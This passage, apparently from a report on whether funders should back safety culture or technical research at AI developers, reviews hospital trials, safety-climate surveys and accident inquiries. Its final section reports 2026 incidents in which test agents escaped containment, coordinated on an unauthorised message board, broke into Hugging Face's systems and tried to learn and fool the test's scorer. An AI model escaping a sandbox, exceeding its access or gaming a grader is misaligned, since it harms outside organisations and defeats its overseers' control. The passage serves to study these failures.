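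The cultural half started first. Each unit chose at least one doctor and one nurse as team leaders, and the researchers coached them by conference call every other week. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Program Reduces Infections, Saves Lives and Money* (2011) describes this half as training staff to find and fix safety problems and giving everyone, however junior, the power to question colleagues and stop a procedure.

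Across the 103 units that reported data, the mean infection rate fell from 7.7 per 1,000 catheter-days (days on which a patient has a catheter) to 1.4 after 16 to 18 months. The median fell from 2.7 to zero within three months. The estimated reduction was 66 percent in a statistical model that allowed for differences between hospitals.

The study had no control group. Pronovost and colleagues explain that they could not assign units at random because every team wanted the programme and to decide when to start. Nearly half the units supplied no infection figures from before the programme, and nobody checked whether doctors followed the five steps.

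A later trial in two American hospital chains added the missing control group. It randomly assigned hospitals, with 45 intensive care units in total, to start the programme in either March or October 2007. By the last quarter of 2007, the infection rate had fallen from 4.48 to 1.33 in the early group and from 2.71 to 2.16 in the late group, which had only just begun. After statistical adjustment, the programme reduced the infection rate by 81 percent (95 percent confidence interval 43 to 94 percent). The late group's rate also fell below 1 within a year of its start.

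The programme as a whole therefore probably prevented infections. The evidence on deaths is weaker. *Explaining Matching Michigan* (Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of 95 Keystone hospitals with 364 others in the region. Deaths in hospital fell more at the Keystone hospitals, but deaths within 30 days did not fall significantly more.

### The English repeat

In 2009 England's National Patient Safety Agency, a government body, launched a programme called Matching Michigan. More than 200 intensive care units joined, in four groups that started at different times. The infection rate in adult units fell 60 percent, from 3.7 to 1.48 per 1,000 catheter-days, close to Michigan's final rate of 1.4.

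Most of this improvement would probably have happened without the programme. Units joined in stages, and each new group started with an infection rate close to the one the previous group had reached after its training. Units still waiting to join improved as fast as units already in the programme. Infections that patients caught outside intensive care, which the programme did not target, also fell at the same rate.

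That comparison may somewhat understate the programme's effect, because the waiting units could use its materials, which were public from the beginning. The infection counts are also uncertain. *Bloodstream Infections in Critical Care Units in England* notes that units varied substantially in how they detected, diagnosed and reported infections. A unit that tests less blood will find fewer infections, and testing rates varied about eightfold among 17 units that allowed a check.

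Dixon-Woods and colleagues spent around 910 hours observing 19 English units, 17 of which were in the programme, and interviewed 98 of their staff. The programme transformed practice and culture in one of the 17 units, reinforced improvements already under way in five, and changed little in the other 11.

One reason was that English hospitals had less room to improve. The Department of Health had promoted almost the same procedures since 2007, and the first English group's initial infection rate was less than half of Michigan's. Many staff thought they had already solved the problem, and in one unit somebody changed "Matching Michigan" on a file to "Exceeding Michigan".

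Michigan's teams met every six months and talked constantly in between, so doctors and nurses could see what their peers were achieving. English teams had two training events and then little contact. Some clinicians saw the programme as another government demand and suspected that officials would use the infection data to shame them.

The transformed unit's infection rate fell to zero, which shows what the programme could do in better circumstances. Its first infection figures were far worse than the staff had expected. A young consultant (a senior doctor) then built a team of doctors and nurses, and arranged for a senior nurse to watch each catheter insertion and interrupt if anything was wrong. The consultants accepted the same scrutiny, which made it easier for nurses to correct junior doctors.

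The American trial and the English programme suggest that the same package can be valuable in hospitals that neglect known precautions and add almost nothing in hospitals that already take them.

### Checklists and team training in surgery

Surgery provides a similar pair of results. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) reports a study of a 19-item World Health Organization checklist in eight hospitals, from Seattle and London to New Delhi and Ifakara in Tanzania. The team pauses three times: before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the room. Some items are technical, such as confirming the patient has had antibiotics or counting the sponges. Others concern how people work together. For example, everyone in the room gives their name and role, and the surgeon, anaesthetist and nurses each say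 what worries them about the operation.

The researchers followed 3,733 patients before the checklist and 3,955 afterwards. The share who died in hospital within 30 days fell from 1.5 to 0.8 percent, and the share with any major complication fell from 11.0 to 7.0 percent. No single hospital accounted for the result. However, the study had no control group, and each hospital had agreed to appoint a local leader and support the project. In the four hospitals in rich countries, deaths fell from 0.9 to 0.6 percent, which could be due to chance.

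Better completion of the technical steps cannot explain all of the checklist's benefit. Haynes and colleagues tracked six basic safety measures, and the share of patients who received all six rose from 34 to 57 percent, so 43 percent still missed at least one. Better teamwork, the presence of researchers or other changes at the hospitals may explain some of the remaining benefit, but the study's design cannot distinguish between them.

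Ontario then introduced surgical checklists across the province. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach and colleagues, 2014) compared the three months before and after adoption at 101 hospitals, which carried out more than 100,000 operations in each period. Deaths fell from 0.71 to 0.65 percent and complications from 3.86 to 3.82 percent, but neither change was statistically significant. The confidence interval for the odds of death ran from a 20 percent reduction to a 3 percent increase. A modest benefit is possible, but one as large as the one-third drop in Haynes's rich-country hospitals is unlikely.

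Haynes's data collectors followed patients individually, whereas Urbach and colleagues used administrative records, which miss some complications. Three months may also be too short for a team to learn to use a checklist well. Even so, hospitals in Ontario reported using the checklist in almost every operation, and patient outcomes improved little. Operating-room staff can complete the checklist without becoming more willing to speak up.

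American veterans' hospitals put much more effort into changing how teams behave. Their programme trained surgical staff to challenge one another when they saw a risk and to hold checklist-guided briefings before and after each operation. It took two months of preparation, a day of training and a year of quarterly coaching. *Association Between Implementation of a Medical Team Training Program and Surgical Mortality* (Neily, Mills and colleagues, 2010) compared 74 hospitals that had completed the training with 34 that had not yet done so. Surgical deaths fell by 18 percent at the trained hospitals and by 7 percent at the others.

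Deaths also fell further the longer a hospital had been in the programme, which makes coincidence less likely. But the hospitals did not start in random order, and those that trained early may have been better at improving in general. If training caused the whole difference, the effect was about 11 percentage points, which is useful but much smaller than the near-halving of deaths in the first checklist study.

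### Supervisors and inspectors

Outside hospitals, the psychologist Dov Zohar came closest to testing culture alone. In *Modifying Supervisory Practices to Improve Subunit Safety* (2002), researchers regularly asked workers what their supervisors had discussed with them, and told each supervisor every week how often safety had come up. Senior managers saw the same figures and used them to make clear that safety took priority over speed and schedules. Supervisors who received this feedback discussed safety more often, while those in the control groups did not. Minor injuries fell, more workers wore earplugs, and the safety climate improved.

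Zohar changed what supervisors believed their own managers wanted, without introducing new protective equipment or technical rules. Those beliefs are close to the definition of safety culture used here. The method is cheap, but it requires senior managers' backing, and the injuries it reduced were minor.

Inspection is a stricter approach. California's workplace safety agency randomly selected some businesses in dangerous industries for inspection, which created a natural experiment. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 inspected businesses with 409 similar, eligible businesses that were not inspected. Inspection reduced injuries by 9.4 percent and the cost of injuries by 26 percent. The study found no loss of jobs or sales.

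This is some of the best evidence that outside scrutiny can reduce harm, because the businesses did not volunteer to be inspected. However, the inspectors had legal power to demand entry, order changes and impose fines, and they had specific rules to enforce. An invited auditor with no power to punish might achieve less. The study also measured injuries rather than attitudes, so a business may have fixed the hazards the inspector found without changing its culture.

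### Separating culture from procedure

If the procedures produced most of the benefit in these trials, the results support developing good methods and getting organisations to use them, whereas they support funding culture directly if most of the benefit came from changes in habits.

The Michigan study cannot settle this, because Pronovost and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure the culture programme's contribution separately. The later randomised trial has the same limitation, since its hospitals also received the whole package. The Michigan study does show, however, that hospitals can change a practice substantially without any work on culture. At the start, only 19 percent of the hospitals included chlorhexidine in their intensive care units' catheter-insertion kits. The researchers sent the hospitals' chief executives the evidence for the disinfectant and asked them to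 stock it. Six weeks later, 64 percent had it on their catheter carts. A letter was enough because the request was specific and cheap, and the chief executives had no reason to refuse it.

The English units offer a better test, because most ignored the cultural half of the programme. Dixon-Woods and colleagues found that only 3 of the 17 distributed the safety survey meant to start discussion among staff, only 3 displayed their infection rates publicly, and 11 had trouble getting executives involved. Yet staff in all the units knew the procedures and widely used them, as did staff in the two units outside the programme. Apparently, they had adopted the procedures because of several years of government pressure and professional agreement, rather than because of the programme.

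Culture mattered more where practice was still uneven. A junior doctor told the researchers about inserting catheters while wearing gloves but no other protective equipment, because the senior doctor in charge worked that way and would make life miserable for anyone who objected. The junior doctor knew the correct procedure and had access to the equipment, so more evidence or another checklist would not have helped, but a nurse with the authority to interrupt might have.

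A broader review, *Promoting a Culture of Safety as a Patient Safety Strategy* (Weaver, Lubomski and colleagues, 2013), was also inconclusive. It covered 33 studies of efforts to improve culture in hospitals, including team training and regular ward visits by executives. In 29 of them, culture or patient outcomes showed some improvement, but a better score on a staff survey counted as an improvement even if no fewer patients were harmed. Most of the studies only compared the same hospital before and after the programme, and the reviewers rated the overall strength of the evidence as low.

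Culture programmes seem to reduce harm mainly by getting people to use precautions that already exist. Zohar's experiment suggests that this can work without adding a new procedure, and results from the veterans' hospitals suggest that sustained training achieves more than a form. However, the English results indicate that an organisation can adopt good procedures without a culture programme, and that such a programme adds little afterwards.

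### The cost of preventing one infection

The Michigan programme is one of the few for which researchers have published both costs and effects. Hugh Waters and colleagues (2011) studied six of the hospitals and found, according to Johns Hopkins Medicine, that the programme cost an average of $161,000 per hospital, mostly in staff time. Each hospital avoided an average of 29.9 bloodstream infections a year. It also avoided 18.0 cases of pneumonia in patients on ventilators, which another part of the project aimed to prevent. The cost per infection was therefore

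$161,000 ÷ (29.9 + 18.0) ≈ $3,360

which matches the published figure of $3,375 apart from rounding. Counting only the bloodstream infections raises it to about $5,400. A hospital spent about $36,500 on treating each of these, so the programme paid for itself several times over if it caused the whole reduction.

Herzer, Niessen and colleagues (2014), in *Cost-effectiveness of a quality improvement programme to reduce central line-associated bloodstream infections*, used national averages and a lower estimate of what an infection costs a hospital. They assumed that, without the programme, 52 of every 1,000 patients with a catheter would develop an infection, and that 15 percent of infections are fatal. The programme costs $540 per patient, or $540,000 for 1,000 patients. With the 81 percent reduction from the randomised trial, it prevents 42 infections and about 6 deaths, at roughly $12,800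 per infection prevented and $85,000 per death prevented, before any savings. Each infection costs the hospital $18,793, mainly because the patient occupies a bed that could have gone to someone else, so the programme saves the hospital about $250,000 after its own cost.

The following table repeats this calculation with smaller effects. The second row uses the trial's raw infection rates, which fell to 30 percent of their starting level in the early group and to 80 percent in the late group.

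| Reduction caused by the programme | Infections prevented per 1,000 patients | Programme cost per infection prevented | Net result for the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81% (adjusted trial result) | 42 | $12,800 | Saves $250,000 |
| 63% (trial result without adjustment) | 33 | $16,500 | Saves about $70,000 |
| 43% (low end of the trial's confidence interval) | 22 | $24,200 | Loses $120,000 |
| None beyond the existing trend | 0 | No benefit to divide by | Loses $540,000 |

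On these figures, the programme has to cause a reduction of about 55 percent to pay for itself. The last row is an extreme version of what happened in England, where infections fell by 60 percent but the programme may have caused little or none of the fall. An evaluator who only compared infection rates before and after the programme would have judged it excellent value.

Simpler campaigns have cost less per infection prevented. *Effectiveness and Limitations of Hand Hygiene Promotion on Decreasing Healthcare–Associated Infections* puts the cost of a hand-washing programme at about $164 per infection prevented. According to *Economic evaluations and their use in infection prevention and control*, a Canadian region spent $6.7 million over four years standardising its infection-control procedures and recorded 4,739 fewer infections, or about $1,400 for each one. These programmes covered infections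 of every kind, many of them less dangerous than those from catheters, so the figures do not show that procedures are better value than culture. The cost of preventing harm still varies widely within a single industry, even when researchers can count the harm directly.

The cost to an outside funder could be lower than any of these figures, because the hospitals supplied most of the labour. In Herzer's breakdown, staff time accounts for $171,000 of the programme's $192,000 annual cost to a hospital after the first year. A funder that paid only for coaching and materials would get a lot of safety work for its money, as long as the hospital was willing to supply the staff time.

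### How much carries over to AI developers

All the hospital trials took place where adequate methods already existed. In the three-probability model, T was close to 1, and the programmes worked by raising C, the chance that an organisation adopts an available method. Those conditions are the most favourable for culture spending, because more research would have added little. AI developers have some useful precautions, such as monitoring agents and testing models before release, but no equivalent of the five steps for inserting a catheter. The trials give some reason to think that a culture programme could make developers apply their existing precautions more reliably, but less reason to expect it to help with dangers for which no adequate method exists.

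The trials also provide very little evidence about H, the chance that a developer holds back, because no organisation in them had to give up anything comparable to what a developer might lose. When a nurse stops a doctor from inserting a catheter, the doctor carries on correctly a few minutes later. A developer that stops training a model because nobody knows how to make it safe may lose months of work and its position in the market.

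The harm that worries funders of AI safety is also too rare for a trial to count. Before the programme, the Michigan units had reported 695 catheter infections a year, so a reduction of two thirds was visible within months. If an industry instead suffered one catastrophe every ten years on average, and a culture programme halved that rate, the chance of a decade without a catastrophe would rise from 37 to 61 percent. Either ten years without a catastrophe or a single catastrophe would therefore be only weak evidence about whether the programme had worked.

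An evaluator could count smaller failures at AI developers, such as near misses, instead of rare large ones. Those figures are easy to misread, because a company whose staff become more willing to report problems will record more of them even as it becomes safer. The Michigan project reduced this risk of misreading by having infection specialists from outside the intensive care units count infections, using a national definition that predated the project. AI developers have no agreed definition of a near miss, and outsiders can see their internal records only when invited. A programme could also reduce small failures without affecting large ones, if the two have different causes.

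Technology also changes faster in AI than in hospitals. The right way to insert a catheter stayed much the same for years, so hospitals could make it routine and keep the benefit. Herzer and colleagues report that the original Michigan units maintained their lower infection rates for ten years. A developer may replace its models and the tools around them several times in that period. Specific routines from a training programme would soon be out of date, although a general habit of listening to junior staff might last longer.

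AI developers may also be less willing to adopt such programmes than hospitals were. In Michigan all the teams wanted the programme, and hospitals could save money by preventing infections. A developer that slows down may help its competitors, a risk the hospitals did not face when they prevented infections. Organisations that volunteer for a trial are also likely to be those that least need the programme.

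Of the 17 English units, all willing participants, one changed profoundly and five more gained something, so about a third benefited. In the hypothetical one-developer example, a culture programme needed about a one-in-three chance of having its full effect to match research. The English units' chances of success were lowered by starting from a higher standard than most AI developers, but raised by having a tested list of precautions and a harm they could measure. Their results are a reason to doubt that such programmes usually work, though the rate should not be read as an estimate for AI companies.

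An outside funder lacks the two forms of influence that were most effective in these studies: legal authority and the support of respected colleagues inside the organisation. In California, inspectors with legal authority reduced injuries at businesses that had not asked for help. Support from colleagues was most effective in Michigan and in the English unit that was transformed. The English agency had official standing but not enough of that support, and most units changed little. A foundation can still pay for coaches and an independent count of failures, and it can look for a developer whose own managers want them.

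## Safety surveys, accident records and accident inquiries

Controlled trials of safety-culture programmes are rare, and none covers a disaster. Psychologists have far more data from surveys of safety climate, which show that workplaces with a better climate have somewhat fewer injuries. Investigators have also reconstructed a few disasters almost hour by hour. Their inquiries show how a capable organisation can come to accept a fatal risk, but not how often that happens or how much a better culture would have helped.

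### How well a survey predicts injuries

*Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues, 2009) combined 90 studies from industries such as steelmaking, fishing and health care. Correlations run from −1 to 1, and a negative one here means that more favourable views of workplace safety went with fewer accidents. The correlation between one person's view of safety and that person's accidents was only −0.14. For the average view of a work group or organisation, it was −0.39, perhaps because an opinion that colleagues share is more likely to reflect real conditions.

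Most such studies compare a survey with injuries that have already happened, but staff who have seen a colleague hurt may think worse of their employer afterwards. Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010), in *Safety Climate and Injuries*, therefore sorted 53 results by whether the survey or the injuries came first. Only 11 tested whether safety climate predicts later injuries, and for these the correlation was −0.24. Earlier injuries predicted a group's later safety climate slightly better, at −0.29. The difference could be chance, but injuries seem to change survey answers about as much as safety climate predicts injuries.

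The last column converts each correlation into the share of people or groups with a better-than-median climate who also have fewer injuries than the median. This assumes that both measures follow a bell curve. With no correlation, the share would be 50 percent.

| Comparison | Correlation | Better climate and fewer injuries |
|---|---|---|
| One person's view and own accidents (Christian and colleagues) | −0.14 | 54% |
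| Group's view and its accidents (Christian and colleagues) | −0.39 | 63% |
| Group's view and its later injuries (Beus and colleagues) | −0.24 | 58% |
| Group's earlier injuries and its later view (Beus and colleagues) | −0.29 | 59% |

On these figures, a culture programme could plausibly reduce ordinary injuries only slightly. A good result would be to move a typical group's climate from the 50th percentile to the 69th. Even if the whole correlation of −0.24 were due to climate's effect on injuries, this would lower the group's expected injuries only from the 50th percentile to about the 45th.

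Beus and colleagues also estimated that the true correlation could lie anywhere from −0.65 to 0.18 depending on the setting, so in some workplaces climate may not predict injuries at all. Climate also predicted injuries less well as researchers counted them over a longer period. The only part of climate that consistently predicted later injuries was whether staff believed that management was committed to safety. This gives funders some reason to try changing what executives do before they pay for training engineers.

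More recent work has not settled whether climate causes the difference. He et al. (2019), in *How it safety climate formed*, call safety climate a "robust predictor" of safety outcomes, but they base this on the earlier meta-analyses, and their own study is about what produces a good climate. Min, Jang and colleagues (2024), in *Association between the safety climate and occupational injury*, studied Korean workers, and Shabani, Moen and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Climate and Occupational Injuries in the Iron and Steel Industries*, studied workers at four sites in Tanzania. Both studies were cross-sectional, measuring climate and injuries at a single time, so they cannot show which came first.

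### Who reports the accidents

The same staff often rate the safety climate and report the accidents it is compared with. In the individual-level studies that Christian and colleagues collected, 92 percent of the measures of accidents or safe behaviour came from the workers themselves. Someone who is unhappy at work may rate safety poorly and also remember more injuries, which would create a correlation even if climate had no effect on injuries.

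This bias does not seem to be the main explanation. For groups, the correlation was stronger where researchers used medical or official records (−0.42) than where staff reported the injuries (−0.21). Few studies used records, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but the bias would have produced a gap in the opposite direction.

Official records are also biased. Beus and colleagues cite an American government audit suggesting that up to two thirds of workplace injuries and illnesses go unreported, partly because workers fear punishment or the loss of a bonus. Suppose a company with a poor culture has 60 injuries a year and its staff report a third of them, while a company with a good culture has 30 and its staff report them all. The records would show 20 injuries at the worse company and 30 at the better one. If a good culture generally encourages reporting, the true link between climate and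 injuries is stronger than the published correlations.

The more serious gap for AI is that most of the injuries in these studies were minor. Only two of the 11 results on later injuries were limited to injuries serious enough that American employers must record them. Across those two, the observed correlation was −0.08, from 50 groups in total. That is too little data to show that safety climate matters less for serious harm, and it doesn't support assuming that a company with a good survey score is less likely to have a catastrophe.

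### Challenger and the Boeing 737 MAX

The evidence on catastrophes comes mostly from inquiries. The space shuttle's booster rockets had rubber O-rings in the joints between their segments to keep hot gas from escaping. The design did not allow for any damage to the rings. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded one. They calculated that a ring could lose more material than that and still seal the joint, so they classed the damage as an acceptable risk. Further flights brought back more eroded rings, but each safe landing seemed to confirm the calculation, and engineers came to expect the damage.

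On 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, argued against launching Challenger the next morning because freezing weather was forecast. Their managers overruled them after NASA objected. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people on board. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) emphasise that schedule pressure had reversed the burden of proof. Engineers had once needed to show that a launch was safe, but those urging caution now had to prove that it was unsafe. The managers sincerely believed that the launch was safe.

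The engineers did speak up, so a culture in which people speak up would not have been enough. Kroll and colleagues point out that dissent also needs standing and a real capacity to affect the decision. In the three-probability model, NASA lacked H, the willingness to hold back.

After Challenger, NASA redesigned the joint and reorganised its safety management, which allows a rare comparison of a technical repair with a cultural one. The new joint did not fail on any of the remaining 110 flights. In 2003, however, the shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth because a piece of insulating foam had damaged its wing during launch. Foam had struck shuttles many times before, and managers had come to treat it as a maintenance problem. The accident board found that many of the organisational failings behind Challenger remained. One agency's history proves little in general, but in this case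 the technical repair outlasted the cultural one, although it protected only against the failure that had already occurred.

At Boeing, the drift happened during design. When Airbus announced a more efficient rival aircraft, Boeing decided to fit larger engines to its existing 737, which was quicker than designing a new plane and would spare airlines the cost of simulator training. The engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down. According to Barkett and colleagues, MCAS was at first a minor system for rare situations. Boeing then gave it more authority over the aircraft and let it depend on a single sensor, and judged each change acceptable. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor data led MCAS to push two aircraft into dives that killed 346 people.

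Boeing employees had done much of the safety analysis on behalf of the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and FAA managers had overruled some of their own engineers. Decades of mostly successful cooperation had led the FAA to trust Boeing instead of checking its work.

The 737 MAX fits the theory less well than Challenger does. Normalisation of deviance is supposed to happen without anyone knowingly trading safety for money, but Barkett and colleagues also write that Boeing's engineers knew the risks and that the company overrode their concerns under commercial pressure. Kroll and colleagues write that Boeing suppressed safety activities. This matters to a funder because training and better reporting can help managers who have misjudged a risk, but managers who knowingly accept one will change course only if someone with power makes them.

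### The trouble with studying failures

Inquiries start with a disaster and work backwards, so they leave out organisations that behaved the same way and had no accident. Suppose, for example, that 80 of 100 hazardous organisations gradually accept departures from safe practice and the other 20 do not. Four of the 80 have a disaster, and so does one of the 20. Investigators would find such departures in four of the five disasters and might well blame them, although the disaster rate is 5 percent in both groups.

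Hindsight adds to the problem because investigators know which warning mattered, whereas managers at the time saw it alongside many others that were not followed by accidents.

Barkett and colleagues accept part of this criticism. They chose Challenger, the 737 MAX and the reactor accident at Three Mile Island because the records are so complete, and they acknowledge that such cases cannot show how often drift ends in failure. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found signs of normalised deviance in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, health care and rail. The review makes it more credible that drift happens, but it also makes drift less useful for predicting disasters. If drift occurs in every industry, something else must help to explain why only a few organisations have disasters.

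### High reliability against normal accidents

Researchers who study high-reliability organisations, such as aircraft carriers, look instead at what successful organisations do. They theorise that good practices can make up for unreliable equipment. Staff treat small irregularities as warnings, check one another's work and investigate failures more to improve the system than to assign blame. Many people share responsibility for safety, but everyone knows who makes each decision.

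The sociologist Charles Perrow reached a gloomier conclusion from Three Mile Island, where a reactor in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The control-room indicators were confusing and partly contradictory, so the operators misunderstood the problem and made it worse. Perrow argued that such accidents are "normal", meaning inevitable sooner or later, in systems that are both complex, so that parts can interact in ways nobody expects, and tightly coupled, so that a failure spreads before anyone can stop it. A better culture can postpone an accident in such a system but cannot rule it out, and extra safeguards may add to the complexity that causes it. Perrow thought that society should give up nuclear power and nuclear weapons.

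The two theories are hard to test against each other. When a supposedly high-reliability organisation has a disaster, its admirers can conclude that it was never highly reliable, and when a complex system runs for decades without one, Perrow's followers can reply that the accident has yet to come. Studies of high reliability also have a selection bias, because they leave out organisations that had the same good habits but failed anyway. The political scientist Scott Sagan compared both theories with the history of American nuclear weapons. No weapon had detonated by accident, but he found so many close calls, and so much reluctance to learn from them, that he sided mostly with Perrow.

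Kroll and colleagues adopt a middle position from the engineer Nancy Leveson. Extra controls can help if engineers derive them from an explicit model of the whole system and keep the model up to date. A redesign that removes the hazard is better still, because it reduces both danger and complexity.

For a funder, the main question in this disagreement is whether a careful AI developer can operate a dangerous system safely or can only decline to build it. If Perrow's argument applies to advanced AI, spending on culture is valuable mainly when it leads developers to hold back or choose simpler systems. The high-reliability practices developed where staff could gain years of experience with a fairly stable technology, whereas AI developers replace their technology every few months.

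### Peer inspection in the nuclear industry

The American nuclear industry's response to Three Mile Island is probably the best-known attempt to improve safety culture across a whole industry. A presidential commission blamed how the companies and their regulator had approached safety, and called on the industry to set and police its own standards. In December 1979 the electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every company that ran a power reactor joined, and their dues funded the institute.

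About every two years, an INPO team that includes staff on loan from other plants visits each site, watches people work and grades the plant. The institute also circulates incident reports, filling what had been a serious gap. Eighteen months before the Three Mile Island accident, the same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and the operators made a similar mistake, but no effective warning reached the Pennsylvania plant.

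Several kinds of pressure made companies take the inspections seriously:

- INPO announces the grades at a private meeting of chief executives, so each one learns how the company compares with its peers.
- The industry's mutual insurer requires INPO membership and takes the grades into account when it sets premiums.
- The companies knew that another bad accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them.
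- The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, could shut a plant down.

At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, years of peer criticism from INPO had little effect until the regulator intervened. In March 1987 the regulator closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty in the control room. INPO then wrote to the owner's board of directors condemning the company's management, and the owner's top executives soon left.

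In the early 1980s a typical American reactor produced about 60 percent of the electricity it could have and shut down automatically several times a year. By the early 2000s a typical reactor produced about 90 percent, and many went a whole year without an automatic shutdown. No large American power reactor has had a meltdown since 1979.

It is unclear how much of this was due to INPO, because all the companies joined at once, leaving no comparison group. After the accident, the regulator also imposed new rules on control-room design, operator training and emergency procedures. Companies gained experience, improved their equipment and closed some of their worst plants. From the late 1990s many states deregulated electricity, and almost half of the country's reactors passed to owners who earned more when their plants ran without interruption. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram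 found that deregulation and the mergers that came with it were associated with a 10 percent improvement in operating performance.

The absence of another meltdown is weaker evidence than it seems. American power reactors had completed roughly a tenth of their operating time to date when Three Mile Island happened. If the risk had never changed, a single meltdown would have had about a one-in-ten chance of happening that early. There has also been at least one very close call since. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse found that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the pressure. Neither INPO nor the regulator had noticed the hole in the years it took to form.

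INPO is still the best precedent for inspections between AI developers, since it probably contributed to real improvement and its members were willing to pay for it. But American electricity companies in 1979 were mostly local monopolies, so they lost few customers by sharing safety information. AI developers compete directly and have no mutual insurer like the nuclear industry's. No American regulator licenses their work as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses reactors. A foundation could pay to design and start a similar inspection body, but it could not supply the pressures that made companies listen to INPO.

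### Applying accident research to AI developers

Barkett and colleagues argue that AI developers already show the four mechanisms they find in past disasters:

- Production pressure: competition between companies and countries makes safety work look like an obstacle.
- False assurance from past success: developers treat good test results and an uneventful release as evidence that the next, more powerful model will be safe.
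- Structural secrecy: the division of work between teams keeps safety concerns from the people who decide.
- Erosion of independent oversight: developers write, carry out and enforce the safety policies that are meant to restrain them.

Production pressure is easy to accept, and false assurance is a reasonable worry for any company that releases a stronger model every few months. The case for structural secrecy and the erosion of oversight is weaker. The paper's evidence for structural secrecy includes the public resignations of safety researchers who objected to their employers' priorities. Those researchers may have been heard and overruled, as at Morton Thiokol, which would make the problem a conflict over priorities rather than a failure of communication. The paper also calls the erosion of oversight perhaps the most advanced of the four, yet it describes the oversight of AI as embryonic.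 If there was hardly any oversight to begin with, it cannot have eroded much, although its absence may be just as dangerous.

The same difficulty affects the central idea. NASA had a written standard that allowed no damage to the O-rings, and the agency visibly departed from it. Few such standards exist in AI, so it is harder to tell whether a developer is accepting more danger or learning which precautions matter. Barkett and colleagues admit that "consistency is not proof" and that the facts also fit companies that are learning under difficult conditions.

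They propose a useful test in which researchers would track every revision of developers' safety policies and record what came before it. A company that is learning should revise its policy after new safety findings, while one that is drifting should loosen it after a competitor's move. The test would cost little and could produce evidence against the theory. However, there are only a few developers, each with a few revisions, and the industry moves so fast that almost any change will follow both a new finding and a rival's release. The researchers would need to decide in advance which events count, and the people who judge whether a revision loosens the policy should not know what preceded it.

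The paper's argument also favours culture over research less clearly than its theme suggests. Its recommendations include safety staff with the power to stop a release, anonymous incident reporting and independent investigators, but it also recommends funding interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. The operators at Three Mile Island could not tell the state of the reactor from their instruments, and a more careful attitude would not have fixed that.

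Kroll and colleagues are more sceptical about funding safety culture at all. They warn that its elements are not "deployable artifacts with predictable risk-reduction effects". In their account, culture can make an action possible but does not carry it out. For example, it can allow a junior pilot to override a senior one, but whether the override stands depends on whether the organization has already decided to accept a short-term loss to avoid a larger one.

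The evidence supports Kroll and colleagues' view that the effects of culture programmes are hard to predict. The same infection programme succeeded in American hospitals but seems to have added little in England, and the correlation between safety climate and later injuries ranges from strong to zero. A culture programme with a modest chance of success could still be worth its price, and funders of research also pay for uncertain results. Kroll and colleagues accept that some team training substantially improves safety when it helps people to overcome hierarchy.

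Their warning is more useful as a guide to what to fund. For example, a company can appoint an official critic to argue against each launch, but experiments have found that this has little effect when colleagues know the dissent is only a formality. A more promising model is the "error budget" used by engineers at large internet companies. Managers agree in advance how much a service may fail. A target of 99.9 percent availability, for instance, allows about 43 minutes of downtime a month. If a team exceeds that, it delays new features until the service is reliable again. Managers can usually override the rule, but doing so is deliberately awkward and requires a written review.

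An AI developer could similarly commit to delaying a release if tests showed more than a set level of danger. The funder could then check whether the company kept to the rule when doing so was expensive, which would be more informative than a staff survey. But internet companies accept error budgets because customers leave when a service keeps failing. Kroll and colleagues expect that only regulation or some other outside force will bind a company when safety conflicts with both its short-term and long-term interests.

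## What the 2026 failures at AI developers show

In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during tests. These failures are more direct evidence about AI developers than hospital trials or space shuttle inquiries, and their causes are relevant to funding both safety culture and technical safety research.

A failure counts here towards culture if the developer knew of a precaution that would probably have prevented it but did not apply it, which means C was too low in the three-probability model. It counts towards research if no adequate method existed, which means T was too low. Some failures count towards both. The rule is rough because careful organisations also make mistakes, and a single configuration error is weaker evidence of a poor culture than a warning that staff saw but did not act on. Hindsight also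 biases the coding towards culture, because it makes a neglected precaution easy to find after almost any accident.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The test environment should have kept the agents off the internet and apart from one another. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents escaped, and between 11 and 13 July they compromised part of Hugging Face's systems. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents' main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it.

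In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI describes this as reward hacking, in which a model earns a reward in an unintended way without doing the task. Training had sometimes rewarded such behaviour, and cheating became more common over the training runs that contributed to the incident. OpenAI has patched most of the reward hacks it has observed, but it acknowledges that the problem exists in every current frontier model. So no developer seems to have a reliable way to prevent it.

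The test itself made cheating more likely. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and some of these are probably impossible. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI could have removed them, although a test of maximum ability needs some tasks that no current model can do.

The evidence on culture lies in what OpenAI's staff knew beforehand:

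- Around 26 May an internal team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access during training.
- On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to agents in a hacking test that were using a message board, and those on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.
- On 5 July, after the agents' activity had crashed an internal service, staff found that agents had gained administrator control of it. They took the service offline, made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand the significance of the agents' communication.
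- On 8 July agents reached the internet again.

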